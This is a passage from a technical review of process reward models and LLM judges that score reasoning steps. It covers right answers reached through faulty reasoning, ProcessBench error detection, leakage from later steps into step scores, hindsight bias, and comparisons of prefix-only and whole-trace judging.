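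Larger models also reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 problems chosen because every correct answer from the small model had relied on faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with faulty reasoning. o4-mini, an OpenAI model released earlier in 2025, answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with faulty reasoning. These shares are a poor guide to ordinary problems, and newer models may do better.

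Sampling more traces doesn't stop Best-of-N from selecting solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Best-of-N with up to 256 traces and had people check the selected solutions, ignoring minor slips that did not affect the answer. Accuracy generally rose with N, whether they counted all correct answers or only those with sound reasoning, but the second figure stayed lower throughout.

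On AIME problems, correct answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, contained faulty reasoning more often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made more logical errors.

Pass@N sets the upper limit on Best-of-N accuracy, but it counts correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty. Wang and colleagues found that the correct answers counted by pass@N rested on faulty reasoning much more often than those Best-of-N selected. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the gap between the two scores shrank. Part of the improvement that a better scorer seems able to make would therefore come from selecting lucky answers.

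### Whether PRMs find the errors

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct final answer but a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven process reward models (PRMs) on them. The two they released as their main result identified the faulty step in 53.9% and 58.1% of cases, averaged over the four problem sets. None of the other nine averaged more than 38.2%.

These averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B averages 27.8%, for example, largely because it got four of the seven GSM8K cases right. It found the error in about 17% of all 521 solutions.

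A low rate could mean that a right answer goes with errors that are harder to find, or simply that the PRM is bad at finding errors. The published results contain enough to separate the two. Take two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, one on human step labels and one on labels from sampled completions. On the three harder problem sets, they located the first error in these shares of faulty traces:

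| Training labels | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd) | 3.7% | 11.5% |

The PRM trained on human labels found errors only modestly less often when the final answer was correct. The other PRM found errors about a third as often when the answer was correct as when it was wrong. The answer itself cannot have caused this drop, because the PRM scores each step before processing the next. The more likely cause is its training labels, which mark a false step as correct if completions from that step reach the right answer. Errors that don't change the answer may also be subtler, which would explain the smaller drop for the PRM with human labels (first row).

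Identifying the exact step where the first error occurs is a stricter test than Best-of-N selection, because a PRM could miss that error and still give the trace a low score for a later one.

### Best-of-N accuracy as a test of PRMs

Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly tested PRMs by their Best-of-N accuracy. That test can give a good step scorer a low score. Suppose the generator writes trace A for the tank problem and a second trace that repeats the false first step but then correctly subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. Trace A has no valid steps and the second trace has one. The correct answer is 45, so a scorer that counts valid steps fails by picking the second trace, while a scorer that ignores the steps and recognises 45 as correct passes by picking trace A.

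A bad step scorer can also score well on this test. On Omni-MATH, a scorer that ignored the steps but always picked a right answer would have perfect Best-of-N accuracy on every problem with a right answer in the pool. By the hand-checked figure, roughly four in ten of the traces it picked would be faulty.

Zhang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they compared PRMs trained on three sorts of labels:

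| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found in traces with right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| LLM judge | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

The best PRM in Best-of-8 is the worst at finding errors, and vice versa. But the reversal is weak, because the Best-of-8 scores span only one percentage point, and about two thirds of that gap comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels is slightly ahead, 44.0% to 43.6%. The order also depends on the aggregation rule. Ranking traces by their lowest step score gives 64.1%, 65.6% and 65.6%.

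Best-of-8 hardly distinguishes three scorers whose F1 differs by up to 16 points. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model (ORM) beat all but one of the process reward models (PRMs) in Best-of-8, but its F1 was only 38.9 when they used it to score partial solutions and locate errors.

The results by problem set fit the annotation figures. On GSM8K, where right answers seldom come from wrong steps, the PRM trained on sampled completions had the highest F1 of the three, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the one trained on human labels. On easy problems, whether a solution can still succeed is a decent guide to whether its steps are valid, but on hard problems it is a poor one.

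A PRM can do well on both tests. The two that Zhang and colleagues released had the highest F1 of any PRM in their comparison, and the larger one also had the highest Best-of-8 accuracy. The team trained them only on solutions in which an LLM judge and the sampled completions agreed on where the error was. This filter cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million and, with hard labels, raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5. The judge could catch wrong steps that the completions had recovered from, but any errors that both methods missed would have stayed in the data.

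### The drift towards scoring the answer

A PRM is supposed to score the process, but its scores may depend mostly on the last step, which usually contains the answer. Under the product or the minimum, a trace's lowest step score largely decides its rank. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how often the lowest score fell on the final step. The share exceeded 40% for four PRMs:

| PRM | Lowest score on the final step |
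|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 54.6% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 52.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 44.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.2% |

In a trace of seven or eight steps, the lowest score would fall on the final step about 13% of the time by chance. These four PRMs therefore behave much like outcome models in Best-of-N. For the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, the lowest score fell on the final step in 17.5% and 18.0% of traces.

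Zhang and colleagues blame the drift on developers who optimise PRMs for Best-of-N accuracy. This is plausible, since a developer who keeps whichever version picks the most right answers has no reason to prefer one that checks the steps. However, Zhang and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed only the criterion for choosing a PRM. A low score on the final step can also be correct, because a trace may go wrong only at the end.

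A low share doesn't prove that a PRM checks the steps well, either. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and the Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data have the two lowest shares, 9.1% and 9.8%, but they located the error in only 11.4% and 3.8% of the traces with right answers, respectively. A high share is a reason for suspicion, but only a test with labelled steps can show whether a PRM finds errors.

### When only the answer matters

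Someone who only wants to know how much water to add loses nothing by getting trace A. For that person, Best-of-N accuracy is the right measure, and a scorer should predict whether the final answer is correct. A scorer that rejected every trace with a wrong step would serve them worse, because it would discard about four in ten correct answers on Omni-MATH.

That argument fails when someone will use the steps themselves, for example in a proof, a worked solution for students or an agent's actions. It is also doubtful for training. Mang and colleagues trained the same base model once with a reward for the right answer and once with a reward for meeting a rubric written for each problem. They then sampled 1,024 solutions to each 2024 AIME problem. With the rubric reward, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

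Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged whether the solutions were sound, which might favour the rubric. But the share of problems with a correct final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, also rose from about 58% to 84%, and that measure does not depend on Gemini's judgment. So scoring the reasoning during training can also make final answers more accurate.

The rubric also reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50, while errors that could not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

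### Judges and broken reasoning

A prompted judge may also overlook bad reasoning when the result is right, a bias called *fallacy oversight*. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested for this bias on 500 questions from GSM8K, MATH and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one written more clearly than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer with nonsensical reasoning but the same conclusion. A judge that preferred this answer before the rewrite should then switch to the other.

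GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its verdict in 38% of cases. It also changed 3% of its verdicts when it received the same original prompt again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract that and count 35 oversights per 100 cases beyond chance. The results for all seven judges were:

| Judge | Oversights per 100 cases, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
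| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

The last five models are from 2026. None did better than GPT-4o, but all detected the broken reasoning in the great majority of cases.

The test was easy, though. In one example, the rewritten answer calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. A judge could reject that for its style without checking any arithmetic. The judge also always compared the answer with faulty reasoning to a sound one that reached the same result, so it never had to choose between sound reasoning and a correct result.

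Flaws that models produce on their own are harder to spot. Wang and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-4o, to find the solutions with faulty reasoning among those with correct final answers, and none did so reliably. Mang and colleagues compared three small scorers on the same task. A 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of only 0.381, even with its best cut-off. Qwen3-4B reached 0.549 with a prompt that listed common kinds of flaw, and a 4-billion-parameter scorer trained to use problem-specific rubrics reached 0.693. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, was given the same list as Qwen3-4B and reached about 0.90 against expert verdicts. A good judge can therefore find many of these flaws if its prompt lists the kinds to look for.

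### What the judge sees and what it is asked

A judge that sees only the answer cannot distinguish trace A from a sound solution, because both end in 45. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, studied the same situation with agents, using a simulated customer-support desk where an agent looks up orders, checks refund eligibility and then replies to customers. A fixed script produced 100 clean runs. A program then made 300 faulty versions by changing one thing in each, such as leaving out the eligibility check. The final reply was identical in 200 of the faulty versions.

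Mohammadi first gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs with unchanged replies, depending on the type of fault. This looks like partial success, but the judge had exactly the same text in front of it for each faulty run and its clean original. It flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures

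$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flags the faulty run}) - \Pr(\text{flags its clean original}),$$

which was zero for all four of these fault types. On newer software for running the model, the same prompt flagged only 20% to 26% of the faulty runs, and Δ was still zero.

Two things could explain why a judge that checks each step does better: it sees more, and it has a different task. Mohammadi separated them by testing all four combinations. These are the results for faults that left the reply unchanged:

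| What the judge sees | What the prompt asks | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 |

No instruction helped the judge when it did not have the agent's steps. When it had them, it caught most of the faults even if the prompt asked only about the reply, and all of them if the prompt asked it to check each step. The instruction mattered most for less obvious faults. When the prompt asked only about the reply, the judge flagged all 100 refunds the agent issued without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent used the wrong tool.

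Adding the steps made no detectable difference for faults that changed the reply. Δ rose by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.16, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Seeing the steps also didn't make the judge check the reply against them. In 50 runs, the program had added one of four invented promises to the reply. In the original test, the step-checking judge flagged all eight replies with one of these promises, an apology with a voucher, but only one of the 42 replies with any of the other three. One reply it missed claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

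The experiment used one simulated desk, and the program determined how many faults left the reply unchanged. Real faults can be quite different. When Mohammadi had the Qwen model run the desk for 60 episodes, a rule-based check found 13 failures, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. The judge given only the reply caught 11 of the 13, and the judge that checked every step caught 6. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 episodes that passed the check, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. The rules cannot detect two of the fault types, so some of those flags may have been correct.

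## How can later steps leak into the score of an earlier one?

Mohammadi's judge needed to see the agent's steps in order to catch faults that left the reply unchanged. But a judge that sees every step also sees how the solution turned out, which can change how it scores an early step.

### Two scores for the same step

Let $x$ be the problem, $s_k$ the step under review, $s_{<k}$ the steps before it and $s_{>k}$ the steps after it. A judge $J$ can score the step in two ways:

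$$p_k = J(s_k \mid x, s_{<k}), \qquad w_k = J(s_k \mid x, s_{<k}, s_{>k}).$$

In prefix-only judging, which Do and colleagues call causal stepwise evaluation, the judge scores step $k$ after seeing the solution only up to that step. Call this score $p_k$. In whole-solution judging, the judge sees the full solution and gives the same step a score $w_k$. If the score should measure the step alone, the difference $L_k = w_k - p_k$ is *leakage from later steps*. Both scores should be averages over repeated runs, because a judge's verdicts also vary at random.

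Traces A and B both open with "a quarter of 60 is 20", so $p_1$ is the same for both, say 0.3. When the judge sees the whole trace, it might give the step 0.6 in trace A, where the answer is right, and 0.1 in trace B, where the next step points out the mistake. The leakage is then +0.3 in trace A and −0.2 in trace B.

The lower score in trace B is more accurate, but the judge based it on the generator's correction and would still miss the same error in trace A. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) applies a similar standard to models that must answer as if it were an earlier date. An answer that relies on later knowledge counts as a failure even if it is true.

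In the GPRM paper, Zhang and colleagues argue against scoring a step alone. They say its correctness depends partly on how later steps use it, because some steps only prove useful in hindsight. That is a good reason to consider later steps when the score covers usefulness, but it doesn't apply to whether an arithmetic statement is true, because later steps can't change that.

### Four routes

Most obviously, a final answer that looks right can raise the scores of the steps before it. A judge that has worked out 45 litres for itself, or has the answer key, may see the same number at the end of trace A and assume that the steps were fine. Lukassen and colleagues illustrate fallacy oversight with the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same rule would make 3.1 greater than 3.25.

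A false claim can also look settled because later steps rely on it. Step 2 of trace A subtracts 20 from 60 as if the 20 were established, and in a long trace a dozen steps might reuse an early mistake. This reuse is poor evidence for the claim, because the generator has the earlier steps in its input when it writes each new one, and it tends to build on them. Do and colleagues argue that judging a trace in retrospect can make it seem more coherent than it is and hide early flaws.

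Under some prompts, a later correction can keep a mistake from counting as an error. The step-scoring prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the judge the right answer and the model's full output, and defines an error as a mistake without an explicit self-correction. If a correction in the next step counts, then the false first step of trace B is not an error. It isn't "redundant" or "mechanical" either, because both require a correct step, so it falls under "useful", the category for everything else. A rule like this may suit someone who wants to reward self-correction, but it can't measure whether each step is valid.

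The last route lowers the score of a sound step. Suppose a trace says that a quarter of 60 is 15 and then that 60 − 15 = 35. If the judge detects that 35 is wrong but attributes the mistake to the first step, it penalises a true statement for a later error. It also gets no credit if the task is to locate the first error.

### When the ending is good evidence

A judge that uses the ending is not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose that 70% of steps are right, and that the final answer is right after 90% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones. For 100 steps, the numbers are:

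| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong step | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Chance that the step is right | 87.5% | 25% | 70% |

By Bayes' rule, a right answer lifts the estimate from 0.7 to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.63}{0.72} = 0.875.$$

Taking the answer into account makes the judge's estimate more accurate on average, reducing its mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.13. But it makes the estimate worse for 16 of the 100 steps: the 9 wrong steps that precede a right answer and the 7 right steps that precede a wrong one.

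A check of the final answer also misses the 9 wrong steps. All 72 steps come before a right answer, so the ending can't help separate the 9 wrong steps from the other 63. A step score that reflects the ending doesn't help someone who has already discarded the traces with wrong answers and wants to find the faulty traces among the rest.

The ending can also offset what the judge finds in the step itself. Suppose the judge flags 70% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones, whether or not the final answer is right. A flag lowers the chance that the step is right from 0.7 to 0.25. A right final answer then triples the odds, which raises the chance to 0.5, so a judge that would have rejected the step now has no reason to favor either verdict.

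This assumes that the judge can tell whether the answer is right. Without an answer key, it can only assess whether the answer looks right. If it accepts wrong answers as often as the judges in Iyengar's analysis did, an answer that looks right should raise the estimate from 0.7 to only about 0.77, not to 0.875. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) goes further and argues that a model that can't judge the answer is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, because the reasoning has more to check.

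### Hindsight and outcome bias in people

Psychologists studied both problems in people long before language models. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) gave people historical, political and clinical cases and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated the reported outcome as more likely to have happened and changed their minds about which details were relevant. Both effects appeared whether or not the outcome was likely, and even when the report was false. In two further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated what they would have known without it and what others had known, an error called *hindsight bias*.

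Replications of the original experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from the reproducible-research group FORRT, lists three. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, and the other two failed, including one from 2025.

*Outcome bias* affects how people judge the quality of a decision, rather than the probability of an event. In five studies in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles together with their results. They rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the bias again.

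The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result could give them information about luck but little about the thinking. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't justify their ratings. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) later examined when it is justified to judge by results. For a reasoning trace, that depends on how well the judge can check the step. A judge that can work out a quarter of 60 with certainty doesn't need the ending to score that step. When a judge can't follow a step in an Olympiad proof, the ending is legitimate evidence, but the step's score then partly measures the outcome.

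### Hindsight in language models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

A newer test had a different result. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, it learned that the outcome had happened and had to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. With $F$ for the estimate without the outcome and $H$ for the one after learning it, the measure is

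$$b = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[H(O_k) - F(O_k)\right].$$

Hindsight bias would make $b$ positive, but it was negative for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both settings tested). The upper confidence bounds ranged from −2.42 to −0.29 percentage points. Jhang treats these falls as descriptive because the planned test was for a rise.

The models may have overcorrected. When Jhang kept the retrospective question but dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates rose by 3.93 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points for Gemini at its high setting. But the models may also have known the public test items, and the wording of the retrospective question may have lowered their estimates. Jhang's review cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who did find shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared clinical timelines.

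These tests involve everyday or medical events, so they don't show how much a judge's score for a line of algebra would change. They suggest that telling a judge to ignore later steps is unreliable, since the judge may correct too little or too much. Prefix-only judging avoids this by leaving the later steps out of the prompt.

Even then, hindsight can remain in the text the judge receives. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines tests built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Some of these tests use a model to simulate examination results, and giving that model the diagnosis or the retrospective history had little or no effect on the results it produced. The case descriptions mattered much more. Language models found the diagnosis far more easily from text written afterwards than from a reconstruction of what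 was known when the patient arrived. The paper treats this difference as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

Later steps could also leak into an earlier step's score when a model summarises its reasoning after finishing, or when another model rewrites it for the judge, as in the work of Kim and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. The model writing the new first step already knows the answer, so hiding the later steps from the judge can't fully prevent the leak.

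### Leakage through training labels

A PRM usually scores a step from the prefix alone, but the labels it was trained on may still depend on later steps. Labels from *Monte Carlo estimation* do, because they are based on sampled completions. A soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label is "correct" if at least one does.

Both labels depend on how often completions from a step reach the correct answer, and that rate can be high for a false step and low for a valid one. If completions from a false step recover 25% of the time, eight independent completions give it a hard label of "correct" with probability $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%. A valid step in a problem so hard that only 5% of completions succeed gets the same label 34% of the time.

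Ding and colleagues compared such labels with the human labels in ProcessBench, using four models to write the completions. The labels place the first error too early when the model fails to finish from sound steps, and too late when it repairs a mistake. In the tank problem, a model that continues from "a quarter of 60 is 20" may correct the figure. If the trace goes on to "60 − 20 = 40, so the answer is 40", fewer completions reach the right answer, and the label may put the first error at that later step.

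Errors that the labels placed too early were concentrated on problems the completing model rarely solved. For a stronger Qwen model, errors placed too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, because it was good at repairing mistakes. So with a better completing model, the labels place fewer errors too early but can place more too late.

Ding and colleagues adjust for difficulty by dividing a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If 25% of completions from a step succeed and the model solves the whole problem 25% of the time, the step's label becomes 1, because the step hasn't lowered the model's chances. If the model solves the problem every time, the label stays at 0.25. They also use soft labels for the two steps before the apparent first error, because the real error often comes slightly earlier. Together with cleaner training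 data, these changes greatly improved their PRM's error detection, but a step's adjusted label still depends on whether the model can recover from it.

An LLM judge can supply the labels instead, but if it is given the whole solution, any leakage from later steps into its verdicts carries over into the training data.

### Scoring validity and prospects together

Some researchers deliberately score a step partly by where it is likely to lead, because a valid step can still be a poor way forward. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem: a degree-4 polynomial $p(x)$ has leading coefficient 1, and three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3; find $p(0) + p(4)$. Multiplying out the brackets is valid but slow. Calling the fourth root $r$ and keeping the factors gives $p(0) = 6r$ and $p(4) = 6(4 - r)$, which add up to 24. A search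 has to choose between these approaches, and a score based only on validity gives no basis for preferring the second.

Their model, BiRM, borrows from A*, a classic search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. BiRM scores a partial solution as

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t),$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ estimates the probability of reaching the right answer and $\beta$ sets the balance. One network produces both parts from separate output layers. A language model labelled each step as right or wrong to train the first. For the second, Chen and colleagues tried Monte Carlo labels and a cheaper method that copies the final answer's label to every step.

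In a preliminary test on PRMBench, a scorer trained on validity was better at finding errors in early steps, while one trained on prospects was better in late steps. This may be because a late mistake leaves less room for recovery and so usually ruins the answer. BiRM beat both throughout. In Best-of-N with 128 to 512 traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BiRM averaged 68.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary PRM and 63.6% for majority vote.

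Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie the two quantities together more tightly. In their conditional reward model, a trace enters a "wrong state" when it can no longer reach the right answer. The model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that this happens at step $t$ given that it hasn't happened before. (This $h$ is unrelated to the one in BiRM.) The probability that the trace is still on course, and the reward for each step, are

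$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr), \qquad r_t = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr).$$

If $h$ is 0.1 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, $S(2)$ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted chance of success, so each step gets a definite share of the outcome, and scores mean the same thing across problems. In a beam search with 100 samples on MATH-500, this model reached 63.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, compared with 58.8% for the best of four other scorers.

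By this definition, however, every step before a right answer is free of error. The training objective for such traces is to maximise $S$ at the last step, which pushes $h$ towards zero at every step. Trace A would therefore train the model to treat "a quarter of 60 is 20" as a safe step. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, where Zhang and colleagues at Qwen found relatively few right answers with faulty steps, so such examples may be fairly rare in training, though they would be common on Omni-MATH.

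The gains in Best-of-N and beam search are in final-answer accuracy, a weak test of how well a model checks steps. BiRM produces its two scores before adding them, so someone who wants to locate a mistake could use the correctness scores alone.

### Judged and actual importance

People also use judges to identify the steps that mattered most, which is a different question from whether a step is valid. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by its *advantage*, the change it makes to the probability of a given final answer:

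$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $V$ is the probability of the answer before step $a$, given everything so far ($s$), and $Q$ is its probability after that step. In most of the tests, the answer is the one the trace reached, right or wrong.

Suppose that before a model starts on the tank problem, it has a 90% chance of eventually answering 45. Writing "a quarter of 60 is 20" might cut this to 25%, an advantage of −0.65. The correction in trace B might then raise it to 95%, an advantage of +0.70. If the model had written "a quarter of 60 is 15" at the start, the chance might have risen only from 90% to 95%. That step is correct and necessary, but its advantage is only +0.05 because the model was already likely to answer 45.

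Du and colleagues sampled 50 completions at every step of solutions to 180 mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of a correct answer by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence. Comparing one step's completions with the next step's would reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, so they pooled neighbouring steps with similar success rates. With the eight completions often used for Monte Carlo labels, the same formula gives a minimum detectable change of about 0.7. For the smallest generator, Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

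They then gave four Qwen judges the problem, the reference answer, the full response and one step, and asked for that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. They scored each judge by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of steps and about 0.02 for a random one here. The best judge reached 0.065. Using each half of the sampled completions to predict the other gave about 0.6, which is a realistic ceiling.

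A step's wording was a poor guide to its effect. In one geometry solution, two steps began with a suspected error. The first made no difference, while the second identified a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Fine-tuning models on the measured probabilities helped, but they scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers and only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with right answers. Part of the difference may come from an easy clue, since models that answered wrongly often settled on the answer only in the last step.

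The judges knew how each solution ended but still could not identify which steps had led to that ending. This failure is separate from leakage, because a step's importance depends on the final answer by definition, so a judge has to know the answer to do the task. The experiment had no prefix-only judges for comparison, so it can't show whether seeing the later steps helped or misled the judges. It also covered only Qwen models, and a step's advantage depends on the model generating the solution, since a step that gets a weak model to the right answer may make no difference to a strong one.

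## Do judges score steps better when later steps are hidden?

Judges usually scored steps in mathematics and logic problems more accurately when later steps were hidden, but results were mixed on records of failed agent runs. None of these comparisons isolated the effect of hiding later steps. A judge that scores one step at a time also makes more calls, reads less text in each call and often answers a different question. Any of these differences could change its accuracy, even if seeing later steps had no influence on its scores.

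### Causal stepwise evaluation

In October 2025, Do and colleagues made the most direct case for hiding later steps. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), uses prefix-only judging to score relevance and coherence as well as correctness. A step is *relevant* if it is grounded in the problem and addresses a necessary part of the solution, and *coherent* if it follows logically from the steps before it. In the tank problem, working out how much the water weighs could be correct but irrelevant. After "a quarter of 60 is 20", the step "60 − 20 = 40" is coherent, even though it leads to a wrong answer.

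The test of the method used 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems, taken from two older datasets. Half of each set had sound reasoning and half had at least one wrong step. Models built for mathematics, such as MetaMath and WizardMath, wrote the solutions. Six specialists in mathematics education, three for each set, labelled every step as relevant or not and coherent or not. The correctness labels came from the older datasets, one of which comes from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which scores steps for validity and redundancy.

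The new labels correlate with whether a solution succeeds. Among the flawed GSM8K solutions, 52% of those with only relevant and coherent steps still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others.

Seven judges then scored the steps, once with CaSE and once with the whole trace in view (the baseline that the paper calls Best-of-N, with N = 8). The table shows how often the judges agreed with the correctness labels, in percent:

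| Judge | GSM8K, whole trace | GSM8K, CaSE | MATH, whole trace | MATH, CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.2 | 85.6 | 49.9 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2 | 89.7 | 71.4 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.2 | 87.4 | 64.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.2 | 92.9 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.7 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 92.2 |

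Every judge improved, by an average of 20 points on GSM8K and 17 on MATH. Accuracy on the other two qualities changed little. For relevance, it rose by an average of 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH, and for coherence by 0.4 and 2.3. Accuracy fell in 8 of these 28 comparisons.

Do and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good steps and bad steps, which penalises a judge that approves nearly every step. Averaged over the three qualities, macro-F1 rose for all seven judges on GSM8K. On MATH, it fell slightly for two of them, from 0.731 to 0.728 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.741 to 0.736 for Qwen3-32B.

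These results fit poorly with the concern, raised in the paper, that judges overrate a step's coherence when they can see later steps. If that were the main problem, hiding the later steps should have improved coherence scoring at least as much as correctness scoring.

### Using the scores to choose training data

Do and colleagues also used CaSE to choose solutions for fine-tuning. Other researchers had built a training set called s1K by choosing 1,000 worked problems from a pool of 159,000 for difficulty, diversity and quality. Do and colleagues chose 1,000 solutions from the same pool in which every step passed CaSE's checks for relevance and coherence. Models trained on this selection were more accurate than models trained on s1K, at 18.9% against 16.7% with 4 billion parameters, 24.4% against 18.9% with 8 billion, and 36.7% against 30.0% with 32 billion. These percentages are consistent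 with three runs on a 30-problem test such as AIME, where the largest gain would be two problems per run.

A second experiment removed low-scoring steps from a later version of s1K and kept the rest of each solution. This also helped, but selecting whole solutions gave larger gains.

The experiments support filtering by relevance and coherence, but they don't show that hiding later steps made the filter better. Showing that would require a comparison with training data selected by the same criteria, but by a judge that saw the whole trace. Do and colleagues also report that the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning became more coherent and relevant, but those scores came from CaSE, which had also selected the training data.

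### Does the gap come from leakage?

Do and colleagues infer leakage from the size of the gaps. Smaller judges gained most from having later steps hidden, which they take as a sign that later steps influence these judges more easily. But small models also tend to handle long inputs worse. If the whole-trace judge had to label every step in one output, a small model could also match verdicts to the wrong steps. Either problem would also produce larger gains for smaller judges.

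The gains are also less regular than the explanation suggests. GPT-4o gained only 2.4 points on GSM8K but 10.1 on MATH, where it gained slightly more than Qwen2.5-32B.

The experiment has no condition that hides only the ending, but the MATH set allows a rough check. Every solution in it reaches the right final answer, including the half with flawed reasoning. If a right answer made judges too lenient, hiding it should help most on this set. The gain in correctness was larger on MATH than on GSM8K for Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-4o, and smaller for the other five judges. The two sets differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the final answer is the main cause.

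The published scores have a further problem. Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy, $e = 1 - a$ its error rate, and $t$ the share of all steps that are wrong and that the judge flags. Then

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{t}{2t+e} + \frac{a-t}{2(a-t)+e}.$$

For Qwen2.5-72B with the whole GSM8K trace, accuracy is 0.747 and macro-F1 is 0.719, which gives $t \approx 0.216$. At least 21% of the steps must therefore be wrong. With CaSE, accuracy is 0.929 and macro-F1 is 0.788, so $t \approx 0.057$. Adding all the judge's errors to that gives at most 13% wrong steps. (The equation has a second solution in which most steps are wrong, but half of the solutions have no wrong steps at all.)

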